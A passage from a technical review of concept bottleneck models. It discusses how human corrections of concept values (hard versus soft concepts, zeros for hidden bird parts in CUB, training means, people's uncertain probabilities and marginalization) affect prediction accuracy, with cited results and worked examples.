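The main drawback is lower accuracy before any correction. Shin and colleagues found that rounded and sampled concepts started with a higher error than soft ones. The gap closed faster when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first than when they chose at random. This makes sense, because rounding changes a probability most when it is close to one half. For example, rounding to 1 changes 0.51 much more than 0.99.

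Hard concepts also rule out 0.5 as a middle value. Shin and colleagues' threshold treats an entry of exactly 0.5 as "present". A sampling model can accept 0.5 as a probability and draw 1 half the time, but its task predictor still receives only zeros and ones, so this amounts to averaging over the two possible answers.

The table compares the accuracy of soft and hard models on the bird photographs before correction. It includes results from *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026). The studies used different networks and training procedures, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

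| Study | Soft, joint training | Soft, independent training | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havasi and colleagues (2022) | 82.7% | 72.8% | 79.5% (independent) |
| Galliamov and colleagues (2026) | 70.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% (joint), 64.4% (independent) |
| Park (2026) | 67.5% | not reported | 67.3% (joint) |

The advantage of soft concepts appears only with joint training. With independent training, the hard models did better in both studies that made the comparison, although Havasi and colleagues gave their hard model a more flexible task predictor. An independently trained soft model has a mismatch even before anyone corrects a concept, because its task predictor receives probabilities but did not learn from them. Joint soft models may be more accurate because of leakage, or because the task predictor has adapted to the concept predictor's usual mistakes.

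In the newest comparison, the accuracy gap between soft and hard models has almost closed. Park trained both kinds jointly on the same image network, and the difference on birds was smaller than the variation between training runs. Soft models led by 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Park's latent-class model, which also uses binary concepts but accounts for how they occur together, reached 72.4% on birds. The binary format itself therefore does not explain the lower accuracy of hard models.

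Recent evidence on corrections is more limited. Galliamov and colleagues corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts and found that the accuracy of joint soft models dipped partway through. Hard models started lower and improved slowly at first, but reached high accuracy once most groups were correct. In Park's main intervention test, which leaves out the soft model, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised the hard model's accuracy on birds from 67.3% to 76.8%.

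Corrections can lower accuracy even when the inputs are binary. In Park's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the accuracy of stochastic models, which also use binary inputs, fell after the first few corrections. Park's explanation is that correcting a very uncertain concept greatly changes its logit, which can push the related concepts in the wrong direction.

### Which value to enter for a definite correction

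When a person is sure that a concept is present or absent, the value to enter depends on what the task predictor received during training.

| Input to the task predictor during training | Value for "present" | Value for "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| True labels or hard concepts | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted probabilities | 1, or the median prediction for training images with the concept | 0, or the median prediction for training images without it |
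| Predicted logits | Median logit of training images with the concept | Median logit of training images without it |
| A mixture of two vectors | Mixing weight of 1 | Mixing weight of 0 |

The evidence is strongest for the first row. For predicted probabilities, the usual values are 0 and 1. Corrections with these values helped Koh and colleagues' joint bird model but made Havasi and colleagues' joint models less accurate. The reasoning about familiar inputs supports using the medians, but these studies did not test them, so it makes sense to try both options on labelled images held out from training.

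If neither option improves on the uncorrected predictions, the model probably needs retraining.

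## What happens when "cannot tell" is entered as zero

When a person cannot see a body part, a common practice is to enter 0 for the concepts that describe it, as if they were absent. Shin and colleagues call this "nullifying void concepts". They found that it can make a model misidentify birds even when the model had predicted every concept correctly.

### Corrections that should change nothing

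Shin and colleagues selected the CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, then simulated a person correcting more and more of those concepts. Each correction only confirmed a prediction, so the model's answers should have stayed the same, but the error kept rising, to more than seven times its starting level.

The cause was that the procedure entered 0 for every concept belonging to a part that was not visible, whatever the species. The researchers compared the results with and without this step. That comparison matters because leakage can also make error rise after several corrections, as Almudévar and colleagues found.

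Shin and colleagues advise against entering zeros for hidden parts. They give the example of the Black Tern, a species with black wings, for which "black wing" should not be set to 0 just because the wing is out of sight.

Most answers may still be correct after the sevenfold increase in error, because the error probably started low. Each species has its own combination of class-level concept values, so a photograph with every concept right should be easy to identify. The choice of photographs also meant that entering zeros could hurt but not help, as the following table shows.

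| Species label for the hidden concept | Model's prediction | Effect of entering 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | A right value becomes wrong |
| Present | Absent | A wrong value stays wrong |
| Absent | Present | A wrong value becomes right |
| Absent | Absent | A right value stays right |

Among photographs with no concept errors, only the top and bottom rows can occur. On ordinary photographs, a zero will sometimes fix a concept that the model wrongly predicted as present, but this should be much rarer than the harmful case. Koh and colleagues' independently trained model got only 3.4% of concept values wrong, counting errors in both directions, whereas roughly a tenth or more of the values are "present".

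A few wrong values can change the model's answer. Shin and colleagues report that a single mistake in concept prediction raised the task error on birds by 25%. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) entered wrong values to imitate human experts' mistakes and found a marked additional loss even when the errors were slight.

Similarly, one of the editing methods in a later paper, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, sets to zero every concept not labelled as present, so absent and unknown concepts get the same value.

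### What the zeros mean to the task predictor

Class-level labels give every Black Tern a 1 for "black wing", whether or not the wing is visible, so a task predictor trained on them has never received a Black Tern with a 0 for that concept. For this predictor, 0 means that the species does not have black wings, so entering 0 for a Black Tern whose wing is hidden gives it false information.

In an invented example, suppose the weight from "black wing" is 2 for the Black Tern and −2 for a paler species. The model predicts 0.97 for the concept and gives the Black Tern a probability of 95% and the paler species 5%. A person then reports only that a branch is hiding the wing. Entering 0 for the concept reduces the Black Tern's lead in score by 4 × 0.97, or 3.88, and its probability falls to 28%.

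Entering zero for a hidden wing also overwrites all twelve concepts that describe it: six colours, two shapes and four patterns. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, a data loader adapted from Koh and colleagues' code, lists these twelve among the 112 concepts that most studies use.

The training data probably contain some all-zero colour groups, even though every bird has some colour. The original data have 15 wing colours, but the concept list keeps only brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff. A species whose wings the workers mostly labelled blue, green or red would therefore have six zeros, as would a species for which no colour won a majority. The task predictor can learn from such species that six zeros indicate a rarer wing colour. It would then treat a hidden black wing entered as six zeros as evidence for those species.

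In other groups, it is normal for every concept to be zero. The list keeps only "notched" out of six tail shapes, and only black out of 14 eye colours. Entering zero for the shape of a hidden tail means recording it as not notched, which will often be correct. The harm from entering zeros depends on which part is hidden and which of its concepts were kept after filtering.

In models that pass logits to the task predictor, the effect of entering 0 also depends on whether the 0 is a concept value or a logit. In their appendix, Koh and colleagues set the *corrected value* of a hidden concept to 0. If their percentile rule then converts that value, the task predictor receives the 5th percentile of the training logits, which is strong evidence that the concept is absent. If the 0 is entered directly as a logit, it means a probability of one half. The appendix's wording fits either reading, so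 anyone reimplementing the procedure should check which one their code follows.

### When the training labels also use zero for hidden parts

Entering 0 is easier to defend if the training labels also record hidden parts as 0. The task predictor then learns that 0 means "absent or hidden", and a person who enters 0 for a hidden wing follows the same convention.

The value is still ambiguous, which makes predictions less accurate. In the earlier example of two equally likely species, 90% of Black Terns and 10% of the paler birds have black wings. If the wing is hidden in 40% of the photographs of each species, a 0 occurs in 46% of Black Tern photographs (the 40% with hidden wings, plus a tenth of the other 60%) and in 94% of photographs of the paler species. A predictor that has learned these frequencies gives the Black Tern a probability of 33% whenever it receives a 0. That is too low for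 a hidden wing, which should leave the probability at 50%, and too high for a wing that is visibly not black, which should lower it to 10%.

CUB's raw labels do not follow this convention strictly. Workers recorded presence separately from certainty, which ranges from "not visible" to "definitely", so a hidden part can be marked present or absent. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of little more than a bird's head for which the worker marked body and tail concepts as present. Conversely, in about 6% of all image-concept pairs, the species label is "present" but the worker recorded "absent", typically because the concept was not visible. A model trained on the raw labels would therefore often, but not always, receive a 0 for a hidden part.

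Researchers who use the processed labels usually lose the distinction altogether. By default, the PyTorch Concepts loader supplies these labels without consulting visibility. An optional setting draws labels at random according to the workers' certainty, and gives "not visible" a probability of one half instead of zero. (Its default table needs correcting before use. It has the same probabilities for present and absent concepts, so a concept that a worker marked as definitely absent would come out as present.)

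Saralajew and colleagues ran a test that, though designed for another purpose, bears on how much a separate value for hidden parts would help. They trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' labels alone, without the photographs, coding "present" as 1 and "absent" as −1. They then replaced uncertain labels with 0, which in this coding is a third value. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds both with no labels replaced and with the "not visible" labels replaced. Replacing every label not marked "definitely" reduced accuracy to about 25%.

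This evidence suggests that using zero for both "absent" and "cannot tell" reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, on CUB when training and testing share one convention. However, each label comes from a single worker, and the labels are noisy enough to hide a modest benefit from separating the two. The test also measured overall accuracy, not how the model responds when one person enters "cannot tell".

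Switching to per-image labels to make zero a valid entry lowers accuracy considerably. Saralajew and colleagues' joint model identified 72.6% of the birds when trained on class-level labels but 58.2% with the workers' labels. Corrections may also stop helping, as they did in most of Shin and colleagues' tests without the majority vote.

Class-level labels also cause problems for visible parts. Most of CUB's Black Terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on class-level labels could identify the white ones correctly by wrongly predicting that their underparts were black. A person who enters the white they see may therefore make the model's classification worse.

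In medical datasets, a 0 often can mean either that a concept is absent or that its status is unknown. Koh and colleagues' knee data use 0 for features that nobody assessed, and *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) codes both uncertain and negative findings in chest x-rays as 0. Entering 0 for unknown labels is riskier when they are not missing at random. One simulation in *Measuring What Matters* makes a label three times as likely to be missing when the concept is present as when it is absent. Filling those gaps with zeros would mislabel a disproportionate share of the present concepts. The benchmark instead leaves missing labels out of the training loss, which avoids training the concept predictor on false zeros.

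### Leaving the model's prediction in place

The rule in Koh and colleagues' main text instead corrects only visible concepts, so a hidden wing keeps the values the model predicted for it. On the photographs in Shin and colleagues' experiment, this rule would have avoided the damage from entering zeros, because every prediction there was already right.

Skipping hidden concepts is also more realistic than avoiding zeros by entering the species' typical value whether or not the part is visible. Shin and colleagues reached 0% error by correcting every bird concept, which suggests that their simulated person entered typical values even for hidden parts. Nobody could read those values off the photograph, so intervention curves made this way overstate what a real person could achieve.

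The harm from skipping depends on how well the model predicts parts it cannot see. On CUB it probably predicts them quite well, though the reason is not reassuring. Models match the class-level labels on about 95% of concept values or more, while the workers' own labels match on about 82%. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the extra agreement must come from recognising the species and filling in what is typical of it.

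Their occlusion test supports this. They blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's predicted probability fell in a concept embedding model. The average drop was 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. They also cite earlier masking tests, on the same kind of model and one other, which changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Hiding the wing seems to make little difference to the wing concepts in these models, although a blurred patch is not quite the same as a branch.

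So the kept value will usually match the species label when the model has recognised the species. When it has not, the values for hidden parts are likely to be confidently wrong together. Suppose the model mistakes a Black Tern for the paler species because of its head, and predicts 0.03 for the hidden "black wing". If the person then corrects the head concepts, the wing prediction in a standard model does not change. The 0.03 still counts against the Black Tern, although it came from the error the person has just corrected.

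The weights used above determine the size of this effect. Assume the two species would be equally likely with the other concepts corrected and the wing entry set to a neutral 0.5.

| Wing entry | Probability of Black Tern |
|---|---|
| Kept prediction of 0.03 | 13% |
| Zero | 12% |
| Neutral 0.5 | 50% |
| Kept prediction of 0.97 | 87% |

If the bird is a Black Tern and the model has wrongly predicted 0.03, skipping the wing is almost as bad as entering zero. If it is the paler bird and the model has wrongly predicted 0.97, skipping is worse than entering zero, which happens to be correct. Skipping is better when the model has correctly predicted "present", which is by far the most common of the three cases on CUB.

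So for a model trained on class-level labels, keeping the prediction is a better default than entering zero. The case for keeping it is weaker if the model often mistakes the species, because a person most needs to intervene on the photographs it gets wrong. A report that the wing is hidden is also a good reason to trust the predicted 0.97 less, but skipping the concept leaves the value at 0.97.

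## Entering a value between zero and one: the mean, one half, or the person's own probability

When a wing is hidden, the person intervening could enter the wing concept's average in the training data, one half, or their own probability that the concept is present, instead of zero or the model's prediction.

### The training mean

A linear task predictor scores each species as

s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ,

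where the constant b and the weights w differ from species to species. Suppose that concept j is present in a share πⱼ of the training images, and let r be the part of the score that comes from everything else. The score is r + wⱼ when the concept is present and r when it is absent. The average of the two, weighted by how common each value is, equals

πⱼ(r + wⱼ) + (1 − πⱼ)r = r + wⱼπⱼ.

Entering πⱼ produces exactly this score. Entering the training mean therefore gives every species the average of its scores for "present" and "absent".

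To explain predictions, Park rearranges the same sum so that each species' score is the score of an average training image plus a term wⱼ(cⱼ − πⱼ) for each concept, where πⱼ is the concept's mean predicted probability. Entering this mean makes the concept's term zero, so the concept neither raises nor lowers any species' score relative to the average image. With standardized concept scores, entering 0 has the same effect.

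The mean has to be computed on the scale of the task predictor's input. In the earlier example of a logit model, 89% of images had a logit of −4, 10% had 2 and 1% had 8. The mean logit is −3.28, whereas converting the mean probability of about 11% into a logit gives −2.05. Only −3.28 produces the average score.

The training mean can be a poor estimate for the bird in a particular photograph. A typical CUB concept is present in about one image in ten, so its training mean is about 0.1. In the earlier example, the Black Tern and the paler species have weights of 2 and −2 for "black wing" and are assumed to be equally likely when the wing entry is 0.5. Entering 0.1 gives the Black Tern a probability of 17%, hardly better than the 12% from entering zero. For a concept this rare, entering the training mean would probably have prevented only a small part of the damage that Shin and colleagues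 traced to zeros.

The mean is wrong here because it is taken over all 200 species. The visible features have already narrowed the choice to two, one of which usually has black wings, so the chance of a black wing in this photograph is about 50%. If this probability, which statisticians call a conditional mean, replaces πⱼ, the same algebra gives the average score for this bird instead of for all birds.

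Unlike a standard model, Park's latent-class model provides an updated conditional mean after each correction, because it learns typical combinations of concepts and gives more weight to those that fit the correction.

### One half

One half equals the training mean only for a concept that half of the training images have. Most concepts are rarer, and many belong to groups in which only one option can hold. Suppose that every bird in a training set has black, brown or white wings, in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three means add up to 1, as do the three labels of each bird. Entering one half for all three colours gives a total of 1.5, even though each bird has only one wing colour.

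In a linear predictor, the surplus raises the scores of species with the rarer colours. Compared with the means, the entry for black is right, the entry for brown is 0.2 too high and the entry for white is 0.3 too high. A species with a weight of 2 for white wings would therefore gain 0.6 in its score just because a branch hid the bird's wings.

The surplus grows with the number of unknown concepts. Entering one half for each of the six wing colours on the usual CUB list gives a total of 3. Entering it for all 112 concepts gives 56, but an average bird has only about 11 of them.

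Giving each of the three colours one third would make the values add up to one, but it would not reflect that black wings are more common in this training set. The means also work for groups in which some birds have two wing colours or the researchers have dropped some of the options, because they add up to the average total of a bird's labels in the training set.

In a concept embedding model, the entered value is a mixing weight, so entering one half gives the task predictor the midpoint of the concept's "present" and "absent" vectors. If those vectors were (2, 1) and (−1, 3), for example, the midpoint would be (0.5, 2). The task predictor will have been trained on many such mixtures only if the concept predictor was often unsure during training.

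### What a task predictor does between 0 and 1

The algebra for the mean depends on the score changing linearly between "absent" and "present". A task predictor with hidden layers may not be linear, and if it was trained only on zeros and ones, its training examples do not determine its output for values in between. For example, f(c) = c and f(c) = c² agree at 0 and 1, so binary concept labels cannot distinguish them, but at 0.5 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.25.

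A linear predictor trained on zeros and ones is also linear between them, so entering the mean gives the average score. But the function that converts scores into probabilities is curved, so the resulting probability can differ from the average of the predicted probabilities.

Research on prediction with missing data deals with the same problem. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) give an example in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*. An input X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the answer is X² plus noise, and the predictor has learned this relation from complete data. When X is missing, entering its mean of ½ gives a prediction of ¼, but the best prediction is the average of X², which is ⅓.

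*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) gives bounds on this kind of error, which is roughly half the predictor's curvature times the variance of the missing value, given what is known. In the example, the curvature is 2 and the variance is 1/12, which gives 1/12, exactly the gap between ⅓ and ¼. Their result is for continuous inputs, but the same approximation applies to a yes-or-no concept with probability p, whose variance is p(1 − p). For a given curvature, the error is therefore greatest at p = 0.5, when the person is most unsure, and falls to zero when the visible features determine whether the concept is present.

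### When a constant is harmless

Josse and colleagues prove, however, that if the training data also have gaps and researchers fill them with the same constant they use at test time, a sufficiently flexible predictor approaches the best possible predictions as the training data grow. The choice of constant does not matter in the limit, because the predictor can learn a separate response to it. Their proof assumes that the chance of a gap depends only on inputs that are always observed. Le Morvan and colleagues extend the result to every pattern of gaps and almost every rule for filling them, but they warn that the function to be learned may have jumps that make it hard to learn from limited data.

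These proofs are for continuous inputs, where a real value almost never equals the constant exactly. When the inputs are zeros and ones, a real value will often equal a constant of zero or one. *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) shows that the predictor then learns an average of the prediction for a missing value and the prediction for a real one, weighted by how often each occurs.

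The earlier example of two species whose hidden wings are labelled 0 shows this blend. Of the photographs with a 0 for "black wing", 57% have a hidden wing, and the right probability of Black Tern for these is 50%. The other 43% show a wing that is not black, and the right probability for these is 10%. The predictor learned the weighted average, 33%.

A flexible predictor could learn the 50% and the 10% separately if hidden wings had a code that no visible wing produces, such as 0.5 or −1. One half can therefore be a good entry for "cannot tell" if the model otherwise receives only zeros and ones and hidden parts were entered as 0.5 in training. A linear predictor gains less from such a code, because its response to 0.5 is always midway between its responses to 0 and 1.

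The practical benefit of a separate code is less certain than the theory suggests. Bertsimas and colleagues compared filling gaps with the most common category against treating "missing" as its own category, using 41 datasets with missing categorical values. Filling with the most common category lowered average accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06 when they generated the answers artificially. They found no significant difference when they predicted the real answers, which were available for 35 of the datasets.

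In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) randomly deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 numerical datasets. More accurate ways of filling the gaps barely improved the strongest predictor they tested. Predictions improved when they added an input marking which values were missing, even though the gaps carried no information about the answer.

All these predictors were trained on data with missing values. With class-level labels, the task predictor of a concept bottleneck model is trained on data with no missing values, so it has never received a constant that stood for a hidden concept. In a joint model that passes probabilities, values such as 0.5 do occur in training, but they come from images for which the concept predictor made uncertain predictions. Those images may differ from ones in which a branch hides the wing.

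The best value to enter also depends on why the concept is missing. Bertsimas and colleagues show that with a linear relation, the overall mean is the best constant if values go missing completely at random. If large values go missing more often, the best constant is the mean of the missing values. Suppose 10% of birds have black wings, and black wings are three times as likely to be hidden as others. Then 25% of hidden wings are black, so 0.25 is a better entry than 0.1. CUB records whether each part is visible, so one can average the species labels over only the photographs in which the part is hidden.

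### The person's own probability

The model could take a probability from the person looking at the photograph instead of from the training data. In principle this probability is a conditional mean, since the person can take the rest of the bird into account. This approach works only if the person's probabilities are sound and the task predictor responds sensibly to them. Collins and colleagues tested both conditions in the main set of experiments on uncertain human input.

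They used concept embedding models and joint concept bottleneck models that pass probabilities. In both, an intervention replaced the model's probability for a concept with the person's. They usually chose the concepts to correct at random. For comparison, a policy called Skyline always picked the concept whose correction would most raise the probability of the right answer. Nobody could follow this policy in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer and what the person will say, but it indicates how much corrections could achieve.

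Each image in the first dataset, UMNIST, contains ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one. Each concept is whether a particular digit is a one, and the task is to count the ones. A setting δ controls the uncertainty. The label of a zero becomes a random number between 0 and δ, and the label of a one becomes a random number between 1 − δ and 1. The researchers blended each digit with an image of the opposite digit in the proportion given by its label, so that less certain labels had less clear images.

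Models trained on labels with no uncertainty gained much less from corrections when the test labels were even slightly uncertain. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty made the models worse. With half the concepts corrected, embedding models trained at δ = 0.2 or 0.4 performed better on test data at 0.4 or 0.6 than a model trained without uncertainty.

The uncertain labels in this test are not calibrated probabilities. If δ is below 0.5, every true 0 has a label below 0.5 and every true 1 has a label above it, so rounding would recover all the true values. The labels are therefore closer to 0.5 than they should be. At δ = 0.4, the labels for a row of ten zeros add up to 2 on average, so even a model that summed the entries perfectly would get the wrong total. The blending also affects the images, so some of the benefit of training may have come from better predictions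 for the uncorrected concepts.

When the researchers trained ordinary bottleneck models with only five of the ten concepts, corrections became harmful, and uncertain labels increased the harm. Embedding models were safer in this test.

On the CheXpert chest x-ray dataset, the model predicted whether an x-ray had no abnormal finding, using 13 other labels as concepts. Collins and colleagues entered 0.5 for findings marked uncertain and 0 for those marked unknown, then added the same kind of random uncertainty as for the digits. Again, corrections worked less well as the uncertainty grew, and training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit. Because unknown and negative findings were both entered as 0, this test could not show the effect of treating them differently.

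Another test varied the value for "uncertain", using the dataset's original marks. Entering 0 reduced the benefit of corrections, while values above 0 increased it. The value used in training made little difference, partly because only about 5% of the labels were uncertain.

Collins and colleagues say a value above zero helps because it lets the model distinguish uncertain findings from negative ones. But a model can benefit without learning that distinction. If findings marked uncertain are often present, any value above zero is closer to the truth than zero is. An uncertain mark may also be evidence of an abnormality, since a clearly normal x-ray gives little reason for one.

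When a CUB worker marked an answer as only "probably" right, someone has to choose the probability to enter. If "probably present" becomes 0.7, Collins and colleagues enter "probably absent" as 0.3. They tried several values in embedding models trained on labels that expressed no uncertainty, and found that the choice could change accuracy greatly.

The worker also gives one certainty mark for a whole group of concepts, so the mark does not show which options they doubted. Someone unsure about a bill may be torn between "dagger" and "pointed" but certain that it is not rounded. Narrow uncertainty might be entered as 70% on dagger, 30% on pointed and 0 on everything else, while broad uncertainty moves every option in the group away from 0 or 1. Collins and colleagues found that assuming broad uncertainty could make corrections substantially less useful, and they suspect that it makes the person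 seem less confident than the person was.

Arithmetic supports this suspicion. If a worker marks one of CUB's 15 wing colours as probably present and the other 14 as probably absent, broad uncertainty at 0.7 enters 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for each of the others, which adds up to 4.9 wing colours. An entry of 0.3 is also above average for a concept with a training mean of 0.1, so a linear predictor would count "probably absent" as evidence that the concept is present.

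Corrections worked much better when the researchers averaged the workers' uncertain labels over each species and entered the averages. As with other corrections that use species-level values, these results probably overstate what a real person could achieve.

To avoid guessing what people meant, Collins and colleagues built an interface in which people select the plausible options for a feature and drag a bar to set each one's probability. They recruited 89 participants online, who each described all 28 concept groups for two bird photographs. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 annotated groups. About half of the photographs were ones that several trained models of both kinds had all misclassified, so the test is harder than an ordinary sample of CUB.

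Most participants' probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, although many zeros that were easy to get right improved this result. Participants tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. The most common answers were 0 and 100%, with another peak at 50%, the interface's default. An entry of 0.5 might therefore mean that the person was unsure or only that they didn't move the bar.

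The probabilities participants gave for a group of options usually added up to about 100%, but some participants regularly exceeded that. A higher total can be legitimate for a bird with several colours, but it can also reflect overconfidence. Participants also put substantial probability on options outside the usual list of 112 concepts. For example, someone who thinks a wing is 60% likely to be blue and 40% likely to be black would enter only the 40% for black, because "blue wing" is not on the list.

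The embedding models handled these probabilities poorly, and ordinary bottleneck models did worse. Even under the Skyline policy, accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell as the less helpful answers were entered. The policy tended to leave certain concepts, including upperparts colour, until last.

### What training on uncertain labels repaired

Training on uncertain labels made the models less sensitive to a mismatch between the uncertainty in training and at test time. On CUB, it helped with broad uncertainty from individual workers, which was the hardest of the certainty-mark tests. Training on moderately soft labels averaged over each species worked well, even when the corrections came from individual workers.

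Training on softened CUB labels only partly solved the problem with the 89 participants. Models lost less accuracy, but some people's answers still turned a correct classification into a wrong one, and the concepts worth asking about varied with how uncertain the training labels were. Changing the training value for the original uncertainty marks on chest x-rays had almost no effect. Collins and colleagues present most of these results as curves and heatmaps, so the size of the improvement is hard to state in numbers.

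Later work has mostly studied wrong answers instead of uncertain ones. *Measuring What Matters* used a task in which a model sorts fictional robots into two types by their body parts. A simulated expert gave the right answer for each concept 80% of the time. A standard model using the seven concepts that determine a robot's type reached 84.5% accuracy without corrections and 92.0% with perfect ones. The expert's answers raised accuracy to 88.6% when it could correct at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% with no limit.

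A language model that was also right about 80% of the time recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections across two concept sets, compared with 42% for the expert. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to decide how far to trust a person's entries.

When a person's answer may be wrong, the value to enter also depends on how common the concept is. If a person who is right 80% of the time says "present", Bayes' rule gives an 80% probability that the concept is present when it occurs in half of all cases, but only 31% for a concept that occurs in 10% of cases. One fixed number for "probably present" therefore cannot be right for both concepts.

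Other recent work changes how models learn from unreliable labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) corrupted CUB's concept labels more often where the worker had been less certain. Trained on these labels, a bottleneck model identified 73.3% of the birds with the usual loss and 79.3% with the paper's preference-based loss. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how reliable automatically generated concept labels are, but then threshold each label to 0 or 1. This can remove doubtful labels from the training data, but it gives the task predictor no labels between 0 and 1 to learn from.

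No published study appears to compare entering zero, entering the training mean and marginalizing in the same concept bottleneck model. The closest is Collins and colleagues' test of different values for "uncertain" on chest x-rays, but it does not include a training mean for each concept or marginalizing. Outside concept models, *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) compares all three approaches for predicting when a car will change lanes. Its default for a missing observation is the value that normally means no neighbouring vehicle, so the model cannot distinguish an empty lane from a sensor failure.

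## Averaging over the values an unknown concept could take

Marginalizing removes the need to find one number that means "cannot tell". The model computes its answer twice, once with the unknown concept entered as present and once with it entered as absent, and then averages the two answers. If q is the probability that the concept is present and f is the predicted probability of a species, the result is

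q × f(concept present) + (1 − q) × f(concept absent),

with every other entry the same in both runs. For m unknown concepts, the average runs over all 2ᵐ combinations of present and absent, each weighted by its probability.

Both runs use the model's usual values for definite corrections, so the task predictor never receives a number between them. The method still requires a choice of q.

### A Black Tern with a hidden wing

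Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model computes the probability of "Black Tern" as

σ(−3 + 4 × wing + 2 × underparts),

where the two entries are for black wings and black underparts. A person sees that the underparts are black, so that entry is 1, but a branch hides the wing. The probability would be σ(3) = 0.95 with a black wing and σ(−1) = 0.27 without one. In the training data, 20% of all birds have black wings, but 70% of birds with black underparts do.

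| Treatment of the hidden wing | Probability of Black Tern |
|---|---|
| Enter 0 | 0.27 |
| Enter the training mean, 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Average the two answers with q = 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Enter 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Average the two answers with q = 0.7 | 0.75 |

Averaging the model's outputs over the possible values differs from entering the average value because the sigmoid is curved. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019), which studies logistic regression with missing inputs, shows that entering the mean gives too high a probability whenever the score is positive for every possible value of the missing inputs. When all the scores are negative, the sigmoid curves the other way and the probability is too low. In both cases, entering the mean makes the model more confident than it should be.

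In this example, the choice of q matters more than the choice between averaging and entering q directly. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.7 increases the averaged answer by 0.34, while the two methods differ by 0.04 at q = 0.2 and 0.11 at q = 0.7. Changing q also changes the decision, because with both methods the Black Tern's probability is below 50% at q = 0.2 and above 50% at q = 0.7.

### Where the weights can come from

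The simplest weight is the concept's frequency in the training data, which is available for any model. It is sensible when the visible parts of the bird reveal little about the hidden one, or when the model's predictions for hidden parts are unreliable. It is a poor choice in the example because it ignores the black underparts.

The model's own prediction for the photograph takes the visible features into account, and is a good weight if the model has probably recognised the bird. A hard model that samples its concepts already averages over "present" and "absent" with this weight if the hidden concept is left uncorrected. A soft model instead enters the probability itself as the concept's value. In either model, the prediction may be based on a mistake about the head that the person has just corrected.

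In principle, the best weight is the prediction updated by everything the person has confirmed, because it uses both the photograph and the answers. But this requires a model of which concepts occur together. A rough substitute, which needs only the training labels, is the fraction of birds matching the confirmed concepts that have black wings. This is how the 70% was calculated. However, this method ignores the photograph, and as the person confirms more concepts, there are soon no matching birds left. With class-level labels there are at most 200 different concept vectors to match, and one mistaken answer can eliminate the right one.

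Changing the weights cannot add information that is missing from the photograph. Havasi and colleagues point out that a bird's belly may be hidden in exactly the photographs where its colour would determine the species. A well-weighted average then correctly leaves more than one species likely.

### Several unknown concepts at once

When a bird's wing is hidden, twelve of the 112 concepts on the usual CUB list are unknown. Their values have 4,096 possible combinations, which a linear task predictor can score quickly, but if all 112 concepts are unknown there are more than 10³³. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* proves that computing the exact average is NP-hard even for logistic regression with a very simple distribution of inputs, so there is probably no method that stays fast as the number of unknowns grows. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019) avoids this problem by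 giving both the predictor and the input distribution a special structure, but still approximates the average for classifiers.

Most concept bottleneck models that marginalize do so by drawing many samples of zeros and ones and averaging the resulting predictions. For the hidden wing with q = 0.7, this average is typically off by about 0.10 with 10 draws and 0.02 with 200.

The weights have to describe combinations of concepts, so separate probabilities for each concept are not enough. In the earlier training set, half of the birds have black wings, 30% brown and 20% white. Drawing each colour independently produces a bird with exactly one wing colour only 47% of the time, while 28% of the draws have no colour and 25% have two or three. Havasi and colleagues consider this one reason why hard models are less accurate than soft ones. A soft model's task predictor can learn that the three probabilities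 belong to mutually exclusive options, but a hard model's task predictor receives these impossible combinations as input.

### Predicting the concepts in sequence

Havasi and colleagues therefore built an autoregressive model, which predicts each concept from the image and the values it has already drawn for earlier concepts. For example, if the model has drawn black wings as present, it is unlikely to draw brown wings as present too.

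When a person corrects or confirms a concept that comes late in the model's sequence, its predictions for earlier concepts should change too. The model holds the confirmed concepts at the person's values while it samples the rest, then weights each sample by the probability it had assigned to the confirmed values.

The Black Tern example shows how the weighting works. Suppose the wing comes before the underparts in the sequence, and that black underparts occur in 70% of birds with black wings and 7.5% of the others. Of 200 draws, about 40 have a black wing and get a weight of 0.7 each, or 28 in total. The other 160 get 0.075 each, or 12. The draws with black wings then have 28 of the total weight of 40, or 70%, as before.

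The unequal weights make the 200 draws about as informative as 78 equally weighted ones. The draws become even less informative when the person confirms something the model gave a very low probability, and those corrections matter most.

On CUB, the autoregressive model predicted every concept correctly for 81.4% of the photographs, compared with 68.0% for an ordinary hard model. Its species accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 79.5%. It took more than twice as long to train. It is also slower at prediction because it has to draw the concepts one after another. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) found that it took 15 times as long as an ordinary hard model to make predictions on CUB.

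### Correlated logits

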